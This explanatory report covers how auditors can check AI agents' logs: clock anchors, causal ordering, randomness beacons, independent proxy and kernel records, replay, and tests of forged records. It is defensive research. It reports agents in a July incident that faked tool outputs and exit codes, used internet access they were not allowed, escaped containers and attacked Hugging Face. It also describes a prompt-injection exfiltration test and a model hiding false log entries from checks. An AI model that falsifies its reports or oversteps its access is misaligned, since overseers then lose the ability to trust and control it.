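| Action | Local time | Time in the web address | Difference |
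|---|---|---|---|
| Search on Google | 13:10:52 | 16:05:55 | 2:55:03 |
| Open Outlook | 13:19:57 | 16:15:09 | 2:55:12 |
| Reload the search page | 13:26:39 | 16:05:55 | 2:39:16 |
| Log out of Outlook | 13:29:51 | 16:25:04 | 2:55:13 |

Three of the differences agree to within ten seconds and match the change the researchers made. The reloaded page doesn't fit, because the browser reused the old address with the old time in it. On the machine with the correct clock, reopening the same search made the clock look 49 minutes fast. Some stored pages on that machine were off by hours or even days, perhaps because a server's clock was wrong or its header gave the page's upload time.

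Examiners need several time references, preferably from unrelated servers. *Timestamp analysis for quality validation of network forensic data* (2016) proposes statistical tests on the date headers of several outside servers, taken from captured network traffic. Outside clocks also need checking. Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) surveyed web servers and found that about a quarter were at least ten seconds out, and that some clocks behaved in ways no existing model could explain.

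Many events, such as creating a file, have no anchor of their own because they needn't involve an outside server. The examiner can look for the nearest anchors before and after the event, but these can mislead. Suppose somebody sets the computer's clock back five hours in the afternoon and opens a file at 15:02. The computer records 10:02, so the entry appears among that morning's genuine ones in a list sorted by time, perhaps between two anchors that both show the clock was correct.

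The order in which a computer stored its entries can reveal a change to its clock. In a second experiment, with the clock almost four hours slow, the browser numbered its visits in sequence, but visit 118 had a time of 13:21:29, earlier than visit 117 at 16:55:34. Windows also logged the clock change. On a machine whose clock was right, the anchors nearest to a new file were 96 minutes before it and 71 minutes after. Vanini and colleagues rated these as weak evidence that the clock had been right when the file was created, and raised the rating slightly because a search for anomalies had found none.

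The accuracy of a clock mattered in the murder trial of Richard Dabate, who said that an intruder had shot his wife at about 9:05 in the morning. Her fitness tracker recorded movement until 10:05, and her phone showed activity on Facebook at around 9:40. The defence argued that a tracker takes its time from the device it synchronises with, whose clock could be wrong. The prosecution's expert thought an error of an hour very unlikely, and a jury convicted Dabate in 2022. But if the tracker had taken its time from her phone, one wrong clock could have affected both readings.

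All these experiments concern wrong clocks rather than edited records. Vanini and colleagues assume that nobody changed a timestamp after the computer wrote it. This is a strong assumption for an agent's log, because a forger with access to the file can overwrite both parts of an anchor.

### Cause before effect

An examiner without any outside clock can still test whether a set of timestamps is possible. Willassen, in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, starts from a hypothesis about how the computer's clock behaved:

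c(t) = b(t) + d(t)

Here c is the time on the clock, b is a reference clock that never runs backwards, and d is the supposed error. If the examiner supposes that the clock was always right, d is zero. Let e₁ → e₂ mean that the second event could not have happened without the first, and let τ be the recorded time of an event. The hypothesis is wrong if any such pair has

τ(e₁) − d₁ > τ(e₂) − d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the supposed errors at the two events. In other words, the effect still comes before its cause after the examiner has corrected for the supposed error. In Willassen's example, one event has a timestamp in February 2003, and an event that depends on it has one in December 2002. The clock can't have been right both times.

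Willassen's other test is to look for times that the clock could never have shown if the hypothesis were true. A line stamped 14:20, for example, refutes the hypothesis that the clock jumped straight from 14:10 to 14:30.

Both tests can rule out a hypothesis, but neither can prove one. For example, a clock that was an hour slow throughout would still record every cause before its effect, so it would pass. The more linked events there are, the more hypotheses the tests can rule out. Agent transcripts contain many such events because every result depends on its request, and the next request often depends on that result. An agent can't open the file named in an error message, for instance, until it has received the message.

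*Finding Evidence of Antedating in Digital Investigations* (Willassen, 2008) describes a program that looks for backdated documents on Windows disks. The program infers the order of events from sequence numbers, which increase whatever the clock shows, and it exposed backdating in a small experiment. An examiner could run a similar check on an agent's code repository. In Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, each saved version includes the hash of the version before it, so the earlier version must have existed first. If the earlier version has the later date, at least one of the two dates is wrong. This check would miss a history that someone had rebuilt with dates in a sensible order.

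### Random values as a date stamp

A forger can type a plausible clock reading in advance because the time is predictable, but a random number is much harder to supply before it is published. Randomness beacons publish such numbers at regular intervals. NIST, the American standards agency, has run one since 2013, with a new 512-bit number every minute. If a log entry contains the beacon's number for 14:00, somebody completed that entry after 14:00, because the chance of guessing the number beforehand is one in 2^512.

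The number sets only the earliest possible time. A forger working a week later can copy it from the beacon's archive. A trusted timestamp sets the latest time: if a timestamping service received the entry's hash at 14:05, the entry existed by then. Somebody must therefore have completed it at a time t with

14:00 < t ≤ 14:05

Without these two limits, a forger could wait until an auditor asked for the log, perhaps months later. By then the forger would know how the project had turned out, what the customer had complained about and which entries to change. A person has little time to edit within the five minutes and may not yet know what to hide.

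Five minutes is still enough time for software to falsify a log. A harness that falsifies a result as it writes the line can copy the beacon's number as easily as one that records results accurately, so the two limits don't show that the result is true. The number also doesn't date the text around it, because a forger can prepare most of a false log the day before and paste the number in at 14:00.

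An auditor can make such preparation harder by making the work depend on the number. Many test programs can run their tests in a random order set by a starting number, the seed. If the seed comes from the beacon, a forger who wrote the output in advance will almost certainly have the tests in the wrong order and must rearrange them after 14:00, which a program can do quickly. If the seed also chooses the test data, the forger must work out the correct results for data that nobody could have known earlier, and running the tests may be easier.

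Beacon numbers can also put a lower limit on a duration. Suppose a service timestamps the request to run the tests at 14:02, and the result contains the beacon's number for 14:12. At least ten minutes must have passed between the request and the result. The result with the four-second gap could not have contained that number. However, a forger could wait ten minutes before inventing a result.

A nonce is a random value created for a single use. An auditor could put one on a web page that the agent is about to read. Unlike a beacon's number, it is not in any public archive, so a forger who never saw the page cannot look it up. If the nonce appears in the agent's log, somebody or something fetched the page after the auditor added the nonce. If the log contains a visit to the page but no nonce, somebody may have invented the visit, or the harness may have used a stored copy of the page or cut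 off a long result before the nonce.

### Coded light

Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), at Cornell University and elsewhere, have developed a similar technique for video. *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis* describes how they make the lamps in a scene flicker very slightly, following a code that looks like random noise. Any ordinary camera in the room then records the flicker.

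In simplified form, the brightness of one point in the picture at frame t is

I(t) = A + c(t)L

where A is its ordinary brightness, c(t) is the code, which averages zero, and L is how strongly the point reflects the coded part of the light. To find L, the examiner multiplies the brightness in each frame by the code, averages the results, and divides by the average of c². Suppose the code runs +1, −1, −1, +1 and a point has brightness 82, 78, 78, 82. The average of the products is (82 − 78 − 78 + 82)/4 = 2, and since c² is always 1, L is 2. A face pasted in from other footage might have a steady brightness of 80, which gives 0.

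Repeating this for every point produces a second picture, showing the scene as if only the coded light were on. The pasted face would appear in it as a dark patch. If somebody cuts out a few frames, the flicker after the cut no longer lines up with the code, much as a cut in a sound recording can disturb the phase of the mains hum.

A forger has to produce a convincing video and a second, hidden picture that matches it, while knowing less about the code than the examiner. Michael and colleagues argue that this is harder than ordinary forgery, even for a forger who knows the lamps are coded. According to TechRadar's *These scientists have a unique way of tackling video deepfakes*, the hidden pictures are low in detail and time-stamped, a forger must match several of them, and the method works with compressed video and moving cameras.

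*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes LED lighting that can also encode a message, such as the time and place. Consumer cameras take only 30 to 60 frames a second, so the signal has to change slowly, and people would notice changes in brightness at that speed. The lamps instead vary their mix of colours in a way that cameras detect but people don't notice. Because the message doesn't depend on what is in the scene, it is probably less helpful than the Cornell code for finding which part of a picture somebody has altered.

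Text has no close equivalent to coded light, which marks every object in the scene that reflects it. A beacon's number written on one line of a log marks only that line. Using the number to choose test data comes closer, because the number then affects the results. It also matters who controls the planted signal. Michael and colleagues recommend their method for public events and interviews, where the organiser can control the lamps but not the cameras. An auditor would be in a similar position if they controlled a server that the agent must use and somebody else controlled the harness. An operator who controls both the server and the harness can put the right values into a false record.

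### Agents that control the clock or have no outside contact

An agent with administrator rights can usually set the clock of its own machine, which makes its later date readings and file times wrong by the same amount. If the harness runs on a different machine, its timestamps stay correct, and the offset between the two clocks jumps when the agent makes the change. Windows also logs some clock changes with a tick count, the number of milliseconds since the computer started, which keeps rising even when the clock is set back. If the agent changes the clock before the record begins, the record contains no jump, and the examiner needs a time from an outside source to detect the error. The agents in the July incident could falsify a command's output, so they could also have falsified the output of a date command without changing the clock.

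Timestamps that match may come from the same clock. Programs in a container normally read the clock of the host machine, and virtual machines often copy their host's time. If the harness runs on the same host as the agent, its timestamps agree with the agent's date readings even when both are hours wrong.

Properly isolating an agent removes some of the best evidence. METR notes that the July agents often learned the real time through internet access they weren't supposed to have. With better isolation, METR would have had fewer readings, most of them from local clocks.

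An operator can date a run without giving the agent a network connection. Every minute, the harness can place the beacon's latest number in a file inside the agent's environment, write the same number into the record, and send only the record's hash to a timestamping service. A harness rigged to falsify records could delay a number or a hash, but it couldn't obtain a number before the beacon published it or backdate a hash's timestamp. Any delay would only widen the interval in which somebody could have written the entry. If the harness has no outside contact either, the examiner has only local clocks, the order of events and the durations of commands, and a harness that invents results during the run can make all of these consistent.

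## Comparing a record with one the agent did not write

A harness that falsifies its own record usually can't change a record of the same run kept by another party or program. Such a record may exist at the model provider, on the mail server that delivers the agent's emails, or in a monitoring program on the agent's machine. An examiner can compare the two records and look for entries that appear in only one. Dai and colleagues have tested this on several hundred agent runs.

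### The runs and the seals

The study used fourteen programming tasks. Eight re-create faults from real software incidents in small projects with invented data, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs for AI systems to fix. With each model, the study ran every task twice on each of five harnesses, for at most seven minutes per run. Three of the harnesses are products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode) and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent). The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, and another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 was used for 84 runs on three of the harnesses and later for 56 on the other two.

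The sixteen frameworks in the study's audit give an examiner almost nothing to compare. Thirteen keep no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three keep only a running log that the harness writes. In a finer grading, fourteen either keep no lasting session record or rewrite or delete parts of one in normal use. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen main verdicts, and on the other it gave partial credit where the first model gave none. No person checked this finding, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

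To test seals, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider and altered aider so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a closing claim that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

### What readers can tell from one record

An examiner with no second record can only read the first closely. To measure how well that works, the researchers took 115 genuine records and made an altered copy of each, containing one omission, rewrite or fabrication. Three AI models and twenty people then judged the records one at a time, without knowing which were altered. Three people read each copy, and their majority verdict was used.

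| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Genuine records flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged record is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9.8 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.5 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 2.0 | 13% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 3.7 | 22% |

The last column assumes that 7 per cent of records are false. For Claude Sonnet 5, the odds that a flagged record is false are 9.8 × 7/93, or about 0.74 to 1, a probability of 42 per cent. The 7 per cent figure comes from METR's July transcripts and is only illustrative, because the agents in them faked results during the run instead of editing finished records.

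Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by flagging two in five genuine records. A flag from Claude Sonnet 5 would justify a closer look, though the record would still be more likely to be genuine than false.

These rates apply to fairly careful forgeries. The researchers repaired their alteration script five times, until a Claude model that saw both copies side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time. A DeepSeek model picked it 61 per cent of the time, so the script still left some signs. Claude Sonnet 5 detected larger changes no more easily than small ones.

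With the record, the three models correctly named the software fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent when they had only the finished code. However, they overstated how well their evidence was corroborated. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and label whether each rested on anything besides the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 87 per cent of its citations as having such support, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage put the figure at 69 per cent. The two figures were 96 and 41 per cent for Gemini, and 94 and 48 per cent for DeepSeek. An auditor who uses a model to review logs should therefore give little weight to its claim that the evidence is well corroborated.

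The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether the records from the seal test were faithful, it rejected all 14 that contained the invented claim about rerunning the tests. It had some reason for suspicion, since those records contained no output from such a run. When they asked it only what had happened, it quoted the claim as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. Even when asked directly, it could not reliably detect a missing reply. It rejected 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply and 5 of 13 honest records.

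### Where the second record comes from

Every harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on the machine where the agent works, so Dai and colleagues record both. A proxy (a program that relays traffic) logs every request to the model and every reply. A monitor on the machine logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a database that accepts new rows but does not allow changes to old ones. Another small program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, which exposes any later edit to the file.

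The second record is useful only if the harness can't bypass the recorders or write to the database as if it were one of them. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced both conditions by running each harness in a closed network whose only exit was the proxy and giving the recorders their own database account. No connection to the outside succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

A program then splits both accounts into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, one tool request, or one tool result as the harness sent it to the model. If R is the set of units in the harness's record and S is the set in the second record, the program looks for

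S \ R, the units missing from the harness's record, and

R \ S, the units in the harness's record that the recorders never saw.

The paper calls the search for missing units the query and the search for unseen units the reverse check. Here is how they would treat the invented test suite, if somebody had changed "3 failed" to "all passed" after the run and added a second test run that never took place:

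| Unit | Harness's record | Second record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to run the tests | Yes | Yes | Match |
| "3 failed" | No | Yes | The query reports it missing |
| "all passed" | Yes | No | The reverse check reports it unseen |
| Request to open the failing file | Yes | Yes | Match |
| "second run: 212 passed" | Yes | No | The reverse check reports it unseen |

Each harness stores its record in a different format, so each needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code. The program also needs exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately record without sending it to the model. The most common case is the last tool result of a run, since the run ends before the model receives it. The exemptions depend on a passage's position in the record, not its wording. An early draft exempted certain error messages by their wording, but the researchers dropped that rule because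 a forger could have included those words in a false entry.

### Results before and after fixing the rules

The two searches exposed all 28 false records that had passed the seal test. The query found the 14 missing replies, and the reverse check found the 14 invented claims. The researchers then tried the method on altered copies of genuine records, under increasingly strict conditions.

| Runs | When the researchers set the rules | Alterations reported | Genuine records flagged by the reverse check |
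|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | While working on the same records | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Partly after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, later 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | Before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | Before the runs | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek runs, the reverse check falsely flagged 37 genuine records, nearly a third of them, when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool result, which the rules exempted for one harness but not for two others with the same behaviour. Further exemptions reduced the number to 1, but the researchers wrote some of them after seeing the records, so the lower rate may not hold for new records. At the original rate, a flag would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 3.

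They therefore fixed every rule and exemption before starting the GPT-5.5 runs. On the first three harnesses, the searches found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 genuine records. To test whether the rules were too lenient, the researchers compared each of 199 genuine records from these runs and the DeepSeek runs with the second record of a different task, and the reverse check flagged all 199.

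With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/84, or 3.6 per cent. The reverse check flagged 35 of the 36 fabrications and rewrites (97 per cent), so its likelihood ratio is at least about 27. With the same 7 per cent starting point, a flagged record has at least a 67 per cent chance of being false. Including the other two harnesses raises these lower bounds to about 43 and 77 per cent. The bounds are probably somewhat too favourable, because they treat the runs as independent even though the runs share fourteen tasks and a few harnesses.

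The reverse check missed one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool result of a run. An operator who wanted to hide a failure might well choose that line. The proxy has no copy of that result, so only the monitor on the machine could reveal the change.

The results for the two later harnesses needed one correction. The researchers' planned script found only 3 of 8 omissions in opencode's records because it could not read the exported database properly. After they decoded the export, the same search found all 8. The 52 of 56 figure includes this correction. Two of the four remaining misses involved opencode's display copy of a file, which no rule covered.

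### An attacker who has the rules

Dai and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the contents of the second record. They asked it to add one false entry to each of 50 records so that the checks would miss it, then repeated this with 50 other records.

In 65 of the 100 attempts, the model wrote new text, and the reverse check caught all of them. In the other 35, it reused text that the agent's model had written earlier in the run, and all 35 passed. The check tested only whether a passage appeared somewhere in the second record, so it would miss a sentence that the agent's model had written once but that appeared twice in the harness's record.

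The researchers already had a stricter version in which each passage in the second record could account for only one passage in the harness's record. It still allowed some repeated messages, because certain harnesses store the same message twice, and 12 of the 16 reused passages in the first round went undetected. A one-line change allowed repeats only for tool results. In the second round, the attacker knew about this change, but the repaired check still caught all 50 attempts.

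The repair slightly increased false alarms. On the DeepSeek runs, the stricter check flagged 2 of 21 genuine cline records, where the original had flagged none. The evidence that the check resists attackers also comes from only one model, whose 50 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent. A more capable model, or one with more attempts at the same record, might find another gap.

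### When the model also received the false result

The proxy doesn't help when the harness gives the model and the record the same false result. In the experiment where Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed tests as passes in both the model's input and the record, the proxy logged the false output.

The monitor on the machine had also logged the exit code of each test process. The researchers looked for steps where the record showed a pass but the exit code indicated a failure. Across 14 runs, the harness replaced a failing result 11 times. The check flagged all 11 replacements and did not flag any of 14 ordinary runs.

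The false results did less damage to the work than the researchers expected, since the agent still fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs. For the other two runs, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged from the harness's record alone that the faults remained, but when it also had the second record, it judged that the agent had fixed them. Two cases prove little, but they illustrate the danger of treating a second record as confirmation when the same false result reached both records.

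An exit code contains very little information. It can show that a test run failed, but not that somebody changed the figures in a successful program's output. If an agent alters the test program to always report success, the exit code will match the false result.

A process log would probably also have shown that the command recorded in the July transcript never ran, provided the agents couldn't tamper with that log too.

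### Gaps that nobody intended

The query found missing entries in genuine records too. In 19 of SWE-agent's 28 GPT-5.5 runs, the saved record lacked at least one tool call that the model had made. Across the 28 runs, 37 of 412 calls were missing. The harness had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model had sent several at once, and another 14 because they contained an unaccepted setting. The researchers could not explain the other two.

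None of this was deception, but it makes a missing entry weaker evidence of tampering. The query found 29 of the 30 deliberate omissions in these runs, but it also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 5, which would raise a 7 per cent probability of tampering to 29 per cent. All 15 records came from SWE-agent, and for that harness alone the ratio is about 2. The query reported nothing missing in the 56 unaltered records from the other two harnesses, so their ratio is at least about 18.

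An examiner can often use the second record to tell these gaps from deliberate ones. SWE-agent had reported each rejected call to the model in its next request, so the proxy's log contains the explanation missing from the harness's record. A missing call without such a rejection is more suspicious, especially if its result was embarrassing to the operator.

Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records could mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. The records looked orderly and complete, and the researchers noticed the problem only because they had a second account of the runs.

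### Why a seal can't establish completeness

Zhao and colleagues, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, ask what evidence could support a claim such as "a person approved every external email". They allow three verdicts. The evidence contradicts the claim if it shows a single violation. It supports the claim if it shows that the records captured every external email and that a person approved each one. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

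The proof that an agent's log can't establish its own completeness also applies when the operator has signed the log and a timestamping service holds its digest. If an email was never logged, the signature and digest still match the log. The proof assumes that the people running the agent may omit actions but never invent any, and that outside parties keep accurate records.

In the paper's email example, the agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server separately records each approval, and the firm's mail gateway separately records each delivery. For one email, all three records agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, and at 10:02:15 the gateway delivered an attachment with that hash to that recipient.

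The gateway delivered another email that has no approval in the server's log. The agent's log contains a confirmation for it from the agent's own chat window, but this shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click under somebody's account. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim about the whole month.

The agent's sealed log omits the fourth email recorded at the gateway. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it, because somebody else could have used the agent's account. If the gateway also recorded which program had connected, the auditor could probably determine who sent the email.

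The gateway's log can support a claim of completeness only if every external email must pass through the gateway. An agent that could reach another mail service could send an email that appears in neither log. The closed network in the GPT-5.5 experiments met this requirement for model traffic, at least for runs of a few minutes. Few ordinary deployments restrict an agent so tightly.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often their method reaches the right verdict. Their impossibility result doesn't require such measurements, but it assumes that an unrecorded violation was possible.

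### Tracing messages back to transcripts

METR couldn't tell from the transcripts alone whether any were missing, or how many, because OpenAI had chosen which ones to hand over. But METR also had a copy of the agents' message board. Every message on it came from some agent's action, so if the transcripts were complete, each message should match an entry in one of them.

The first version of this test exposed a large gap in the transcripts. METR then had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face, METR could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later traced six, then repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. The researchers concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

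OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. While working with this larger set, METR learned that agents had successfully falsified tool calls.

METR repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the week of the attack and had an AI model search for the action that produced each one. The model found the exact tool call for 93. METR believes that agents in the set also wrote six of the other seven, but it could not trace the last one to anyone.

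Three of the messages appeared on the board about half an hour, two hours and three and a half hours after their agents' transcripts ended. At least some transcripts had therefore probably stopped before the agents did. The latest message is weaker evidence of this, because a background program wrote it, and the agent that left the program running may already have stopped. Two other messages came from one agent whose container had been reset, which erased that part of its transcript. The agent later said in its reasoning that it didn't remember writing them.

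From these results, METR estimates that the agents in its set wrote well over 95 per cent of the board's messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of the activity behind those messages. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was only 100. With seven untraced actions, the true untraced share could plausibly be about 3 to 14 per cent.

The test also covers only actions that left a message on the board, so it misses agents that read the board without posting or did their work elsewhere. And because the test starts from the board, it can't detect messages that somebody had already deleted. Still, it took little work compared with reading the transcripts, and its results led OpenAI to provide a much better set.

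### Observers inside the operating system

The message board existed by accident, so few examiners can count on one. An operator can create a second record deliberately by observing the agent from the operating system's kernel, the central part that starts programs and controls access to files and networks. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without changing the agent or its harness. The system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

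AgentSight reads messages to and from the model at the point where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts them. It also records when the agent or its descendant processes start programs, open files or make network connections. It links each model reply to the events the reply probably caused by checking which program started which, whether an event came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether a file name or command appears in both.

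In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from the page download to the file transfer. A second language model analyzed the trace and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its assigned task. The harness's own log might have shown only a successful command.

An agent can also schedule a program to run later, such as in an hour, the example given in *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The system's scheduler starts the program, so it isn't a descendant of the agent, and it runs far too late for AgentSight to connect it with the model's reply. AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to any file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens or runs that file. In the paper's test, this connected the delayed program to the conversation that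 had created it.

That test was one of only two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels reach unrelated programs or fail to reach related ones. Both systems were built to explain an agent's behaviour rather than to check its log. An examiner would still have to compare their output with the harness's record and look for events in each that are missing from the other.

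Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries they monitor as "tamper-proof", which is too strong, because anyone with full control of the machine can usually switch off or alter what runs in its kernel. Some of the July agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, where they might have been able to tamper with a kernel observer. An observer outside that virtual machine would have been safer, but it would have recorded less detail about individual programs.

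### Cost and privacy

Keeping a second record adds little computing overhead. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4 to 4.9 per cent, with an average of 2.9 per cent. In a separate comparison on one machine, Bao and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.7 to 4.5 per cent for AgentSight and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for AgentLoupe. The proxy that Dai and colleagues used added about a thousandth of a second to each model call.

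The storage needed for the second record depends on the harness. The record needed to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program saved each version. Maintenance is probably a larger burden than storage, since a change to a harness's format could make its splitting rule fail or produce false alarms.

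Privacy is harder to protect. Both the proxy and the kernel observers can read everything the agent sends to the model, which may include customers' documents, source code and passwords. A complete second copy gives an intruder another place to steal this data from. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields needed for the decision, with limits on who can see them and for how long. The gateway in their example stores a hash of each attachment, which is enough to tell whether the agent sent the approved file.

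The same approach would work for much of the two-way comparison, because most units must match exactly. However, a hash can't show that one text is a shortened version of another. The rules for cline depend on this check because cline sometimes shortens a long tool result before sending it to the model. Short or predictable messages are also easy to guess from their hashes unless the recorder mixes in a secret key.

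*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends records that are "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy". Under its proposal, auditors would see permissions and software versions, while a person affected by an agent's action would see only that action, its stated basis, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

### When one operator holds both records

All these comparisons assume that whoever falsified the first record couldn't change the second. An operator who runs the harness, the proxy and the database can rewrite both records so that they agree. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator for most of their results and acknowledge that, without an outside copy, the comparison shows only that the operator's own records are consistent with each other.

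The model's provider may hold its own copy of the model calls. The researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored version of all 708 calls from the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every one matched the proxy's log exactly, and the two searches gave the same results from either source. If an operator had later rewritten the proxy's log, this comparison would have revealed it.

Coverage was less complete for cline and opencode, which receive the model's replies piece by piece as it writes them. OpenAI returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316, all accurate. The remaining quarter or so had no outside copy to check against. The researchers collected the first set within 24 hours, but an examiner who arrives months later may find that the provider has deleted its data.

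A provider's copy, like the proxy's log, doesn't record events on the machine itself. To check those, an examiner needs a monitor that the operator doesn't control, or records from the outside services the agent used.

An operator that is also its own provider has no outside copy of the traffic. This happens when a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers or an AI developer tests its own models. In the July investigation, OpenAI ran the agents, provided the model and supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board. METR's tracing could show that the two records matched, but it could not have detected a consistent change to both. Hugging Face's own account of the attack was more independent, and it matched the transcripts on the date the agents lost access to its systems, 13 July.

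*When Agents Act Unwatched* advises against calling a record "verified" without explanation. The auditor should state who checked it, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the party that acted. Readers can then see whether the operator kept both records, in which case a match between them is only weak evidence of the operator's honesty.

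## Re-running recorded commands and recomputing evaluation scores

An operator who controls every record of a run can make the records agree, but cannot as easily control what happens when an examiner runs the same commands again. If a log records that all 212 tests passed, the examiner can run the tests on the code as it was at that point and count the failures. Checking an evaluation score takes less work, because anyone who has the individual results can recalculate the total.

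### What a command leaves behind

A command that really ran has a duration and an exit code. It may also have changed some files, and later commands may depend on those changes. A false log entry has to fit all of this, as some invented examples show:

| Recorded command | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Download a 2-gigabyte dataset in three seconds | The connection carried more than 5 gigabits a second, and the file is on the disk |
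| Install version 2.1 of a package | Later error messages from the package mention version 2.1 |
| Save a change to the code repository | The repository contains that change |
| Run the test suite | Any report file that the test program normally writes is there, with matching totals |

METR found two mismatches of this kind in the transcripts of the July incident. One was the command that returned without its expected pause and with the output "SPOOFTEST" instead of "REAL". Another command should have created a file and printed some text, but the file did not exist and the printed text was false.

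A missing file can expose a false log entry long after the event, because the output of every later command that lists the folder or opens the file will contradict the entry, unless somebody falsifies that output too. By contrast, a wrong duration appears only once, if the harness recorded it at all.

Exit codes are weaker evidence if they reach the log by the same route as the output. METR reports that one of the July agents found a way to falsify exit codes as well.

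A file can also be missing because a later command deleted it or a container reset removed it. The examiner should check for both before concluding that the command never ran.

### How replay works

Checking consequences one at a time is slow, and a log may not mention most of them. Replay checks them together by repeating the run:

1. Before the run, save the starting state, including every file, program version and setting.
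2. During the run, log every input from outside, such as web pages, clock readings and random numbers.
3. Afterwards, restore the starting state and execute everything again, supplying each logged input at the point where it first arrived.
4. Compare the new outputs with the recorded ones, and stop at the first difference, since later differences may simply follow from it.

This works because a computer in the same state with the same input does the same thing. If s_t is the machine's state at step t, x_t its input and y_t its output, then

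s_(t+1) = F(s_t, x_t) and y_t = G(s_t, x_t)

for some fixed F and G. The starting state and the inputs therefore determine every output. If the record has "all passed" where the replay gives "3 failed", either the recorded output is false or the examiner has the wrong starting state or inputs.

Replay can't test the inputs it takes from the log. If the examiner supplies the recorded "all passed" to the harness as an input, the harness will respond as it did before, and nothing will look wrong. To check that result, the examiner has to run the tests. For inputs that nobody can reproduce, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that the sender sign a commitment to each input, so that the agent receiving it can't later change it undetected.

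### Accountable Virtual Machines

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) combines replay with signed logs so that replay works even when the operator is dishonest. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. In the paper's standard example, Bob runs software that he and Alice have agreed on in a virtual machine on his own computer. Alice relies on that software but can only exchange messages with it.

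A monitoring program on Bob's computer logs every message and every other event that could change the run. Some events, such as signals from hardware, interrupt the software at unpredictable moments. The monitor records where each one occurred in the sequence of instructions, because clock time isn't precise enough to reproduce them. It doesn't need to log what the software reads from its disk, since Alice has a copy of the original disk.

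Alice signs her messages, so Bob can't forge one. Bob's machine attaches a signed hash of its log so far to each message it sends, and Alice keeps these hashes. To audit Bob, she asks for the log, checks it against the hashes and replays it on her own copy of the software. If the replay sends different messages from the ones in the log, Bob's machine did not run the agreed software correctly. Anyone she gives the log and hashes to can repeat the audit without trusting her or Bob.

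Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees, assuming that nobody can break the hashes or forge the signatures. A full audit will detect any message from Bob's machine that the agreed software could not have sent after receiving the same inputs, and no audit will find fault with a machine that behaved correctly. Bob can't avoid detection by altering the monitor, because Alice already has the messages, and no correct run of the software could have produced them.

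Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on Counterstrike, a shooting game that has many ready-made cheats. If a player starts with 30 bullets and fires 31 without reloading, for example, the replay fails because the real game never allows this. The team examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that an audit would detect them all. Four would be detected however they were built, but detection of the other 22 depended on how they had been built. In a trial with four cheats, the audits caught the cheater each time and cleared the honest players.

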